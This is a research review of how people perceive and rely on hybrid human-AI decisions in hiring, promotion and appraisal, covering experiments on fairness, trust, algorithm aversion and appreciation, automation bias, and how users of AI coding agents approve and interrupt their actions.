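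Newman and colleagues then tested hybrids by asking 189 people about a company's annual bonuses. In the four versions, an algorithm set the bonuses alone, an algorithm set them but a human resources team could adjust its figures by up to 10%, the team decided and could consult the algorithm, or the team decided alone. Participants rated the two processes led by the team as fairer than the two led by the algorithm, by 0.47 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that people see an algorithm with a 10% human adjustment much like an algorithm alone. That is plausible, but with fewer than 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the adjustment. The reported tests also compare groups of versions, not those two directly.

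If they are right, the power to make small changes to an algorithm's output affects the reviewer very differently from the person the decision is about. Research by Dietvorst and colleagues, which they cite, found that people were much more willing to use an algorithm for their own forecasts if they could adjust its output by even 2%. This power gives some control to the person making the adjustment but none to the employee waiting for her bonus.

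### What an explanation adds

If people distrust software because they don't know what it considers, a good explanation should help. In the conjoint experiment, offering a "meaningful explanation" made a system more attractive, but respondents were not shown one. Experiments in which participants saw explanations have found less benefit.

Newman and colleagues told 213 students that they were about to record video interviews and that the best performers would go on a shortlist for future job opportunities. Either a human resources professional or an algorithm would score the recordings. Half the students also learned what the evaluator would look at, such as past accomplishments and tone of voice, and how it would weigh them. Knowing this raised perceived fairness by 0.46 standard deviations when the evaluator was human, but had no detectable benefit when the evaluator was an algorithm. Students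 apparently doubted that an algorithm could properly use information about them even if it had it.

Students rated the human evaluator's process clearly fairer than the algorithm's only when they knew the criteria. An applicant who hears only that "someone" will watch her video may have little reason to expect a more considered judgement than software would give. Explanations and human involvement may therefore work better together than separately, although the evidence is weak. In the conjoint experiment, an explanation was worth slightly more when a human was involved, but this was not significant in the logit model.

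Telling applicants why the firm chose its decision-maker seems to do even less. In the second experiment in *&lt;/Click to begin your digital interview&gt;* (Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues, 2023), 302 people in Britain answered interview questions on camera for what they believed was a real company. Some read that the company had chosen an algorithm, or an experienced manager, because this prevents bias and allows objective decisions. They rated the process no fairer than people who received no reason did, even though they had noticed the message and were more likely to believe that the company wanted to prevent bias.

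### When the human comes in

The human can take part before, during or after an AI assessment. *A multi-stage HR-in-the-loop approach* (2025), an article in the *International Journal of Human Resource Management*, proposes a framework for considering fairness at each stage. It recommends joint decisions by humans and AI, along with transparency, fairer systems and more personal communication. The article is conceptual, not experimental, so evidence on which stage matters most must come from other studies.

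The features in the conjoint experiment correspond roughly to the three stages. Human evaluation from the start raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.129, a human making the decision raised it by 0.272, and human review after rejection raised it by 0.156. Applicants value human involvement most in the decision itself, but they also value it considerably at the other two stages.

Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Who should be first?*, studied the order in which humans and AI make decisions. They asked 134 employees in the United States about a company with two rounds of job interviews. In one version, AI interviewers chose who reached the second round, and managers then decided who got an offer. In the other, managers held the first round and the AI made the final choice. On a five-point scale, participants rated the procedural justice of the process at 3.28 on average when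 managers decided last and 2.80 when the AI did. A second experiment, with 183 employees in China and a promotion decision, found almost the same gap, 3.55 compared with 3.06.

The researchers explain this as a mismatch between ability and power. Whoever decides last has more power over the candidate's fate, and people think an AI is not able enough to hold that power. To test this, they described the AI in the promotion experiment either as able to recognise candidates' qualities and rarely missing relevant information, or as limited and liable to miss things. When the limited AI decided last, its power seemed a poor match for its ability, which lowered perceived justice. There was no clear effect of this kind with the able AI.

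This is some of the better evidence for a practical motive. If people objected to an AI having the final say because it cannot show them respect, describing it as more competent should not have helped much. However, in the first experiment, ratings of the match between ability and power were very highly correlated with ratings of justice (*r* = .85), so participants may have been giving much the same answer to both sets of questions.

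Neither experiment tested a human or an AI deciding alone, so the results only compare ways of combining the two. The results also apply only to people who don't yet know the outcome. Suppose the firm choosing whom to promote lets software cut 200 employees to 50 before a manager picks ten. Employees may think this fairer beforehand than letting the software pick the final ten. But 150 of them will later learn that the manager never considered them, and neither experiment tested how people react to such news.

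### Good news and bad news

The evidence conflicts on whether people complain about an algorithm mainly when it decides against them. In Newman and colleagues' first experiment, participants thought promotions were fairer than layoffs, but the algorithm's disadvantage in perceived fairness did not differ significantly between the two.

The six experiments in *For me or against me?*, with 2,794 participants in total, found that people who received an unfavourable decision thought it was fairer and reacted less negatively when it came from an AI rather than a human. The researchers attribute this to the belief that an AI is unemotional. The difference became smaller when they reminded participants that AI can be biased.

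The experiments' results may differ because of who the decision affected. Newman and colleagues' participants read about the workforce of "Company X" as observers, while those in *For me or against me?* reacted to decisions about themselves. A person who has just lost her job may wonder whether her manager disliked her, and that suspicion makes less sense if software made the choice. The earlier experiment was also small enough to have missed a moderate difference. *Applicant Reactions to Artificial Intelligence Selection Systems*, a University of Maryland experiment, told participants that a human or an AI had hired or rejected them. It likewise found that the effect of the decision-maker depended on the outcome, including for participants' views of the feedback and of their chance to perform.

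Although none of these experiments tested a hybrid, they suggest a problem for one. Firms often add a human to reassure people who may be disappointed, but those people may be the most likely to suspect the human's motives.

### When people expect the AI to be more impartial

Many people accept that an AI would be more impartial and still choose the human. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where a human resources manager would evaluate them and one where an AI would. On average they rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). Yet 76.7% chose the manager. They also thought, on average, that the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job. One explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

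Some applicants want a human because they hope to influence the decision in their own favour, which is a less admirable reason than wanting correction or respect. A competitor might call that influence unfair. A stated preference for a human therefore isn't always a judgement that the human is fairer.

By the same reasoning, people should prefer the AI when they expect the human's bias to hurt them. In a second experiment with 369 people, covering hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans, 63% chose a human biased in their favour, but only 19% chose one biased against them. When they didn't know which way the bias went, 37% chose the human. The alternative was an AI described as having no demographic preferences, which made the choice easier than it would be in practice.

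In a third experiment, the bias was only implied. Participants imagined being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on, then chose whether a human or an AI would interview them for a new post. The AI was chosen by 19.3% of those who imagined being respected and 41.4% of those who imagined being looked down on, so most people in both groups still chose the human.

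Koch-Bayram and colleagues studied people's own experience of discrimination at work rather than an imagined disadvantage. In two experiments, one with 209 American job seekers and the other with 302 British participants, people recorded interview answers and learned that either an algorithm or a person would assess them. Overall, participants considered the algorithm less fair. Among Americans who had experienced relatively little discrimination, the algorithm lowered fairness ratings by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, but among those who had experienced relatively more, it made no difference (+0.01). In Britain, the corresponding effects were −0.78 and −0.24, the smaller of which was not statistically significant.

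The penalty shrank but did not become a preference for the algorithm. The regression results indicate that it shrank mainly because people who had faced discrimination expected less of the human, rather than because they thought especially well of the algorithm. In the American experiment, each additional point on the five-point scale of discrimination experience went with a fairness rating 0.22 points lower when a human was to assess the interview, and only about 0.09 points higher when an algorithm was. The British results have the same pattern.

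Experience mattered more than demographic group. Reactions to the algorithm did not differ significantly by gender or ethnicity in either experiment, so an employer can't tell from these whether an applicant will find a human reassuring. An opt-out would let applicants decide for themselves, and those who expect prejudice could stay with the AI. This would help them only if no human with the same prejudices made the final choice.

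## Do employees trust their employer and colleagues more?

There is little evidence that employees trust their employer more when a person and an AI make decisions about them together. In the largest field experiment, applicants reacted about equally well to an AI interviewer and a human one, but a human made the hiring decision either way. There is clearer evidence that people tend to trust a colleague less once they know she used AI, although most of it concerns general uses, such as writing emails, rather than decisions about staff.

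Becker (2026) notes that much research on AI and leadership relies on vignettes. In a working organisation, people can hang up on an AI interviewer, turn down an offer or resign. These actions are better evidence of trust than a rating of an imagined firm, but people take them for many reasons besides a lack of trust.

### An AI interviews and a human decides

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, Jabarian and Henkel randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. They assigned 13,557 to a human interviewer and 40,103 to an AI voice agent, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose between the two.

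The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. At the start of the call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a human would evaluate the interview and make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and analytical test. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer. This is a hybrid decision because the AI collected information and a person judged it. Unlike a ranking system, the AI did not recommend applicants, so the recruiter had no recommendation to override.

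| Outcome | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer (all applicants) | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job (all applicants) | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month (all applicants) | 5.42% | 4.62% |
| Accepted the offer (those who received one) | 92.14% | 93.64% |
| Would recommend the firm (survey, 1–10) | 8.97 | 8.84 |
| Felt discriminated against by gender (survey) | 3.30% | 5.98% |

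For every 1,000 applicants, about eight more were still in the job a month after starting if they had been assigned an AI interview. This isn't necessarily a sign of trust, because AI interviews covered more topics (6.78 on average, compared with 5.53) and may have given recruiters better information about who would suit the job. The reasons people left are slightly more informative. About 59% of leavers in both groups left voluntarily, and that share might have been higher in the AI group if the interview had turned people against their employer. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. But a month is a short time, and the researchers did not ask the people hired whether they trusted their new employer.

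Applicants who received an offer were almost as likely to accept it after an AI interview as after a human one. The difference of 1.5 percentage points was not statistically significant, although a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts includes a fall of about three points. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI, and the comparison leaves out most of these applicants because they were unlikely to receive an offer.

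The survey results have a similar weakness. Jabarian and Henkel found no significant difference between AI and human interviews in how fair applicants thought the interview was or how likely they were to recommend the firm. Applicants found the AI interview less natural, and a smaller share of them reported gender discrimination. But only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and the discrimination result rests on 62 reports in the AI group and 22 in the human group. To check whether applicants were flattering the firm while they waited for a decision, the researchers invited some people to take the survey before the decision and others after it, and found no evidence that the timing changed the answers.

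Fewer people reported discrimination even though a human recruiter made the final decision in both groups. Applicants seem to have judged the process partly by the interviewer. If so, a firm may gain or lose goodwill at the interview even when the same person decides whom to hire.

### Why most applicants chose the AI

Among applicants who were offered a choice of interviewer and made one, 78% picked the AI, whereas most people in Claudy and colleagues' first experiment chose the human. The two results may be compatible, because Claudy's participants were choosing who would evaluate them, while the applicants in the Philippines knew that a human would evaluate them either way. Perhaps people are happy to talk to an AI if a person still makes the decision.

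Convenience is at least as good an explanation, since the AI was available at any hour, including immediately after the invitation. The AI agent also called applicants who did not respond in time and explained how it worked before asking them to choose, which may have encouraged some to stay with it. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that applicants may have expected the AI to be more objective and its interviews more standardised. The experiment can't separate these reasons. Most applicants were in their twenties and applying for entry-level jobs, so senior employees might choose differently.

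Offering a choice can also create a new reason for distrust. Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on both tests, so an employer could treat choosing the AI as a sign of a weaker applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, if firms use the choice as information and applicants don't know it, firms hire more accurately but weaker applicants do worse. Even when everyone knows how firms use the choice, weaker applicants are still worse off than under random assignment. An applicant who thought she was picking a convenient time to talk might reasonably feel deceived to learn that the firm had counted her choice against her.

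The biggest gap in the experiment is that no group had an AI make the hiring decision. It compares a hybrid process with a human-only one, so it cannot show whether the human decision reassured anyone. It does show that a firm can have an AI conduct the interview without much visible loss of goodwill, at least for jobs like these and when a human still decides. The partner firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

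### Recruiters discounted interviews they had not conducted

The same experiment suggests that recruiters relied less on interviews conducted by the AI than on those conducted by recruiters. Before learning the results, 61% of those surveyed expected AI interviews to be of lower quality. In practice, they gave slightly higher scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed. But an increase of one standard deviation in those scores went with only a 4.4-point increase in the chance of an offer, compared with 9.1 points when a recruiter had conducted the interview. Recruiters also gave more weight to the language test when the AI had conducted the interview.

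The estimates come from applicants who attended in person, and the difference was smaller once Jabarian and Henkel controlled for factors such as the recruiter and the job. It was concentrated among recruiters who said that interviews mattered more than tests. One possible reason is that recruiters distrusted the AI. Another is that they learn things from a conversation that they cannot get from a recording, and would discount a colleague's interview just as much. Jabarian and Henkel could not distinguish between these explanations because the only human-led interviews each recruiter evaluated were her own.

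Recruiters also took longer over the AI's interviews. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median time from first interview contact to offer was 6.69 days with the AI and 2.58 days with a human. This more than cancelled out the time saved by interviewing sooner.

### What happens when employers disclose the AI

Other field experiments found that people lose interest when they learn that recruitment involves AI. In *No Thanks, Dear AI!*, a pre-registered experiment by Keppeler (2024), a public organisation approached 2,000 potential candidates instead of waiting for applications. Candidates who learned that the organisation used AI showed significantly less interest in an offer. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* randomly assigned 4,562 jobseekers to different descriptions of how a service would match them with employers. About a quarter fewer took part when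 the description mentioned AI than when it mentioned human matching or gave no source.

Both results measure what people did when they learned about AI, and both are less favourable than the findings from the Philippines. One difference is that the applicants there also learned that a human would decide. They had also already applied for a particular job, so they had something to lose by refusing the AI interview, unlike someone who loses interest after an employer approaches them unprompted.

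People may participate less for reasons other than distrust. The jobseeker experiment examined how AI affects the competition people expect, and someone may stay away because she thinks AI will attract many rival applicants. The effort required also affects participation. *Better Together* (2025) describes two field experiments at a recruitment platform where human recruiters used reports from AI interviews. In one experiment, some candidates dropped out when the interview became compulsory. Completion seemed to depend more on how motivated they were to find a job than on how well they were likely to perform.

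*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Rau and Rilke, 2026) tested online whether adding a human removes the deterrent. Participants prepared applications and decided whether to apply under each of four arrangements: a human evaluator, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and two hybrids of them. Involving the model reduced applications, more among women than men, and the hybrids did not prevent this. Participants were deciding whether to enter a competition set up by researchers, so the result may not apply to a real employer, but it counts against the idea that adding a person is enough to win applicants back.

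*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites more favourable evidence from two mixed-method studies by Zhou and colleagues, in which adding a manager's review after an AI-based rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. These studies address the question more directly than the larger field experiments because they varied the human's role. However, they concern applicants, not employees, and a rejected applicant has no continuing relationship with the organisation in which to find out whether the review was thorough.

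*Building trust in automatic video interviews using various AI interfaces* (Suen and Hung, 2023) measured trust more directly, in a field study of 152 real job applicants who recorded answers to interview questions. It distinguished cognitive trust, which rests on judging something competent and dependable, from affective trust, which is more of an emotional bond. Applicants reported more cognitive trust when AI was used than when it wasn't. Both kinds of trust increased when the system also had a tangible interface and was transparent, while immediacy made no significant difference. These results concern trust in the interview technology, and an applicant who believes the software will assess her competently may still doubt that the employer will treat her well.

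### What surveys of employees can tell us

Trust in the technology and trust in the employer seem to be largely separate. *Employees’ Justice Perceptions and Trust in AI Systems for Performance Evaluation* (Nguyen and Connolly, 2025) analysed answers from 291 people in 18 countries about AI that helps managers evaluate performance. Nguyen and Connolly collected the answers between October 2023 and February 2024, and analysed Eastern and Western countries separately.

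People who expected fair outcomes and procedures from the AI tended to trust it more. Trust in their organisation and managers depended on whether they expected their employer to inform them properly (informational justice). Holding the other kinds of fairness constant, a one standard deviation increase in informational justice went with a rise in trust in the organisation of 0.44 standard deviations in the Eastern sample and 0.53 in the Western one. The figures for trust in managers were almost the same. Trust in the organisation or its managers was not significantly related to trust in the AI. Emotional commitment to the employer was much more strongly related to trust in managers (0.59 and 0.39) than to trust in AI (0.12 and 0.14).

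Everyone answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether employers can earn trust by explaining how they use AI. One of the statements used to measure informational justice was "My employer would provide clear information regarding their use of AI for performance evaluation". People who already trust their employer are likely to agree with that. The whole relationship could therefore come from trust leading employees to expect clear information, and better explanations might not increase trust at all. A considerate boss could also raise both trust and the expectation of clear information.

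Self-reported answers are another difficulty, because when the same person rates everything in one sitting, a good mood or a habit of agreeing can make unrelated opinions look connected. Nguyen and Connolly ran statistical checks for this and found no serious problem, but such checks cannot establish the direction of cause and effect. The researchers acknowledge that most answers were hypothetical, because many respondents' employers did not use AI for appraisals. They also recruited people largely through social media and their own contacts, so the sample does not represent employees in those countries. Most importantly, they did not compare appraisals with and without a human decision-maker, so their results describe attitudes to an AI-assisted process but don't show how much trust depends on the manager's part in it.

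### Colleagues who use AI

In experiments published in the December 2026 issue of *The Leadership Quarterly*, participants supervised employees who created social media posts. The supervisors knew whether each employee had used AI, and could either believe the employee's report of the hours worked or ask for proof. According to HealthDay (2026), employees who did the work themselves had a 68% chance of being believed, compared with 24% for those who used AI.

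This is a good measure of trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, since a supervisor who accepts the report is vulnerable if it is false. But the task may partly explain the size of the gap. AI can produce a post in seconds, so an employee who used it can exaggerate her hours more, and a supervisor might check the claim without thinking less of the employee's character. Mayer and colleagues would call this a difference in perceived risk. A supervisor might treat the two employees more alike when deciding whether to trust them with a client.

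The additional experiments suggest that suspicion about hours is only part of the explanation. Where trust was lower, supervisors also rated the employee's performance and contribution lower and considered the employee less suitable for promotion. However, they judged using AI less harshly than copying a colleague's work.

The loss of trust was substantially smaller when the organisation explicitly encouraged employees to use AI, but it did not disappear. Having no policy damaged trust about as much as banning AI. The researchers warn that employees may respond by hiding their AI use, which would leave supervisors with less accurate information about how the work was done.

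Similar results appear beyond social media posts. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that disclosed using AI, including supervisors, subordinates, professors and investment funds. Disclosure reduced trust in every experiment. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*.

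Worry about errors only partly explains why people trust someone less when she discloses that she used AI. *The transparency dilemma* also reports that people who considered AI accurate reacted less strongly, but still trusted the discloser less. They may think that she avoided effort she owed them, or that she is taking credit for work that isn't hers. These reasons probably matter most in tasks where the recipient cares about the sender's own thoughts.

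Research on managers' emails fits this expectation. In a study of more than 1,000 professionals, employees generally accepted light help such as grammar correction but became sceptical when supervisors used AI extensively, especially for personal or motivational messages (Carrier Management, 2025). Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* reports that 40% of respondents considered managers sincere when AI contributed heavily to their emails, compared with 83% when it contributed lightly. Respondents were more forgiving of AI use in factual emails and of their own use of AI.

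None of these experiments on colleagues tested a hybrid decision about an employee, but they are relevant to a manager who uses an AI ranking to choose whom to promote and then has to tell the unsuccessful candidates. The candidates may trust her less if she admits to relying on the ranking, and may doubt that she considered them at all if she asks a chatbot to write the rejection. The finding about company encouragement suggests that employees would hold her use of the ranking against her less if the firm required it than if she chose it herself. A researcher could test this by giving employees the same promotion decision and varying whether the manager chose to use AI or the firm told her to.

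### Measuring a change in trust

None of these studies measured employees' trust in their employer before and after a human role was added to an AI process or removed from one. A firm that already uses software to decide promotions could run such a study by letting managers override the software in half its departments, chosen at random, and surveying everyone before and after. The effect on trust would be

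effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

where *A*₀ and *A*₁ are average trust before and after in the departments that gained a reviewer, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the averages in the others. Suppose trust rises from 3.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale in the departments with a reviewer, and from 3.2 to 3.4 elsewhere. The reviewer's effect is then 0.2 points, half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest, because trust was rising anyway (perhaps after a good pay round).

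The firm would need to repeat the survey after at least one round of promotions. Employees might welcome the announcement that managers can override the software, then lose trust if they see that managers never do. The firm would also need to test separately the effect of taking managers out of an existing process, since employees may resent losing a human reviewer more than they welcomed getting one.

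## When do people follow an AI recommendation, and when do they override it?

People tend to follow an AI's recommendation when they have no firm view, when they lack the time to check it, or when they can make small changes to it. They are more likely to override it if they have seen it make mistakes or consider themselves good at the task. Most of the experimental evidence dates from before 2020 and concerns simple statistical models. Newer data on AI agents only partly fit this evidence, because people check fewer individual steps as they gain experience but also interrupt the agent more often.

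### Approving the work of AI agents

An AI agent can produce text and also take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with agents that run on the company's Claude models, including Claude Code, which writes software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approve, which lets it act without asking.

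Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full auto-approve in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with only about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean more corrections. Suppose a new user refuses an action in 10% of turns and interrupts in another 5%, correcting the agent in 15% of turns overall. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts in 9% of turns would interrupt nearly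 twice as often but correct the agent in only 9% of turns.

Many interruptions are not corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% of the time because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% of the time because they already had enough help to carry on alone. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

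Experience may not be the only cause of the rise in automatic approval. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that some users may have been adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

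Human involvement was also less common in harder tasks. Among actions that agents took through the interface other companies use to build on Claude, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. One reason is that approving every step takes longer as the number of steps grows.

People who keep approving each step may stop reading what they approve. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, commented in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make AI agents safe. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites an approval rate of 93% for agents' requests. That figure is second-hand and, even if accurate, would show little about how carefully people check the requests.

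The reason is that people often approve a recommendation because they agree with it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, define a decision-maker's responsiveness as the probability that she follows a recommendation when it differs from what she would have decided alone. In their model, the share of her decisions that match the AI's recommendations is

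*a* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*J*

where *q* is the share of cases in which she would have made the same decision anyway, and *J* is her responsiveness. Take a manager who approves 93% of an AI's recommendations. If she would have agreed with 90% of them unaided, she follows the AI in only 30% of the cases where they differ. If she would have agreed with just 50%, she follows it in 86% of those cases. A firm can tell these two managers apart only by recording what they think before they see the recommendation, at least in some cases.

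We also don't know how far the data on agents apply to decisions about staff. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the interface. Programmers can often run the code and see at once whether it works, so they can learn when the agent needs watching, whereas a manager may wait a year to find out whether she promoted the right person.

### Aversion and appreciation

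The two best-known findings about algorithmic advice seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when a human makes larger ones. In the first of five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers. They and a statistical model used the same application details to forecast how well real business students had done. Each participant first saw the model's results for 15 students, their own results, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

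On average, the model would have earned participants $1.78, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, even though people's errors in that task were almost twice as large as the model's. Of all the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that varied what people saw, even those who had seen the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had not seen its results.

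Participants also rated their confidence in both forecasters on a five-point scale. The table compares people who had seen no results with those who had seen only the model's results or only the human's.

| Experiment | Model, results not seen | Model, results seen | Human, results not seen | Human, results seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
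| Airline passengers, own forecasts | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Business students, another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

When the researchers pooled everyone who had seen the model's results, these people were significantly less confident in the model in all four experiments. Seeing a human's results significantly reduced confidence in that human only in the last experiment, where the human was a stranger. In that experiment, confidence fell by 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the stranger, which is not a large difference. People may therefore be lenient mainly towards their own mistakes. This matters because a reviewer usually has to choose between the AI's judgement and her own.

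Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm appreciation*. Across six experiments, people without special expertise relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from an image and forecasting the popularity of songs. Participants preferred the algorithm whether they saw the two kinds of advice together or separately.

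The findings are compatible, because participants in the 2015 experiments also began with a good opinion of the model. Those who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in the human every time, as the table shows. Participants who saw the model err lost that confidence. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers have cited the earlier paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general, when it was about the effect of seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

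Whether people follow an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for the algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than an outside adviser's. Similarly, participants in the 2015 research seemed more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves. A manager might therefore prefer an AI's ranking to a colleague's and still prefer her own to either.

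This suggests that managers at a firm introducing an AI ranking system may follow it readily at first and become warier after a visible failure. But they will see a biased sample of its failures. A poor performer whom the system recommended will be obvious, while an excellent employee whom it ranked too low may leave without anyone noticing the mistake. Managers could lose confidence in a good system after one embarrassing promotion, or keep trusting a system that mostly errs by rejecting good people.

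### How much weight people give the advice

Researchers often measure reliance by asking people for an estimate, showing them some advice, and asking for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the proportion of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a manager rates an employee's readiness for promotion at 60, the AI rates it at 80, and she then settles on 65. She has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the AI's rating, so the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, 0.5 means she averaged the two ratings, and 1 means she adopted the AI's rating. The measure is undefined if she and the AI start with the same rating.

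If a manager scores an employee at 60, the AI scores the same employee at 80, and the firm promotes anyone who scores at least 70, she will follow the AI's recommendation to promote only if she gives its score a weight of 0.5 or more. At a weight of 0.25, she raises her score to 65 but still overrides the recommendation. If she had started at 68, the same weight would have brought her to 71, and the firm would have promoted the employee. The number of overrides therefore depends on how far apart the manager's and the AI's initial scores are, as well as on how much she relies on the AI.

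People usually give more weight to their own first estimate than to anyone's advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) suggested that this is because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's reasons. Logg and colleagues use "appreciation" to mean giving advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person, so people can show appreciation and still give their own estimate the most weight.

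This resolves more of the apparent conflict. An experiment that compares the weights people give to advice will classify someone as appreciating algorithms if she gives a colleague's advice a weight of 0.3 and an algorithm's a weight of 0.4. But if she has the same opinion of the algorithm and must use either its forecasts or her own for all ten students, as in the 2015 experiments, she will probably use her own and look averse to algorithms.

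Managers say they prefer weights close to these invented ones. *Trust and AI weight* (2025) cites research by Haesevoets and colleagues in which managers accepted an AI having about 30% of the weight in a decision. With a weight of 0.3, the employee in the promotion example gets a final score of 66, so she would not get the post even though the AI recommended her.

The 2025 paper reports two surveys about imagined decisions, one of 111 managers on recruitment and one of 210 on performance appraisal. In the recruitment survey, managers who trusted AI more gave it more weight, and their greater willingness to work with it partly explained this. In the appraisal survey, trust was less closely linked to willingness to work with AI among managers who thought the AI had more free will, meaning it could set its own goals and change its intentions. Making an AI seem more like an independent colleague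 may therefore not encourage managers to use it.

These surveys cannot show that increasing trust would increase the weight managers give AI, because relying on AI may lead managers to trust it. Managers may also give AI a different share of a decision in practice from the share they consider proper. Still, the result fits Jabarian and Henkel's finding that recruiters relied less on the AI's interviews than on their own. Both recent studies support the older finding that people discount an algorithm when the alternative is their own professional judgement.

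### When attention runs short

A reviewer with a heavy workload may never form her own opinion to compare with the AI's. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two ways people fail to check automated systems. Complacency is inadequate monitoring of a system that seems to be working. Automation bias concerns the system's advice and leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when she acts on a recommendation that other evidence contradicts.

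They explained both through attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. People can't monitor everything, and it seems safest to stop watching a system that is usually right.

Skipping checks is understandable given how long it takes to find an error. If the AI is wrong about 5% of employees and a thorough check takes 15 minutes, a manager will on average spend five hours reading 20 files to find one error. If the AI is wrong about only 1%, she will need 25 hours. As the system becomes more accurate, she finds errors less often and can more easily justify skipping checks, even though the remaining errors may be just as serious for the employees concerned.

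Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training does not eliminate them. Logg and colleagues found that professionals relied less on algorithms than other people did, which seems to conflict with this conclusion, but the professionals in that experiment were paying attention to the forecasts. An expert with an hour to review 200 files has no chance to use her expertise and may defer to the AI as much as a beginner would.

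Anthropic's data on AI agents support part of this account. As people got used to an agent, they let it run unchecked more often, as we would expect if they were moving their attention to other work. But they also interrupted it more often, which they would not have done if they had stopped paying attention altogether. Some users seem to replace constant checking with occasional intervention. Anthropic did not measure how many of the agent's mistakes users missed, so we cannot tell from the data whether this is skilled supervision or complacency with a few interruptions.

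A heavy caseload can also make people ignore an AI. Raji and Liu include this possibility in their model as a capacity constraint, where responsiveness falls as the AI flags more cases as high risk:

*J* = *b* − *f*(*h*)

Here *b* is the decision-maker's usual responsiveness, *h* is the share of cases so far in which she has seen a high-risk flag, and *f* is a function that increases with *h*. Suppose a system flags employees who seem likely to resign, and the manager should meet each of them. She can do that if it flags three a month, but if it flags 40, she will probably start to ignore it.

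A heavy workload pushes people towards whichever response takes less effort. A busy manager follows the AI by approving a ranked list rather than disputing it, but overrides it by dismissing warnings about 40 employees rather than meeting them all. False alarms make people more likely to dismiss warnings. Raji and Liu cite a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues on software that predicts sepsis, in which even a few bad predictions could make clinicians tired of the alerts.

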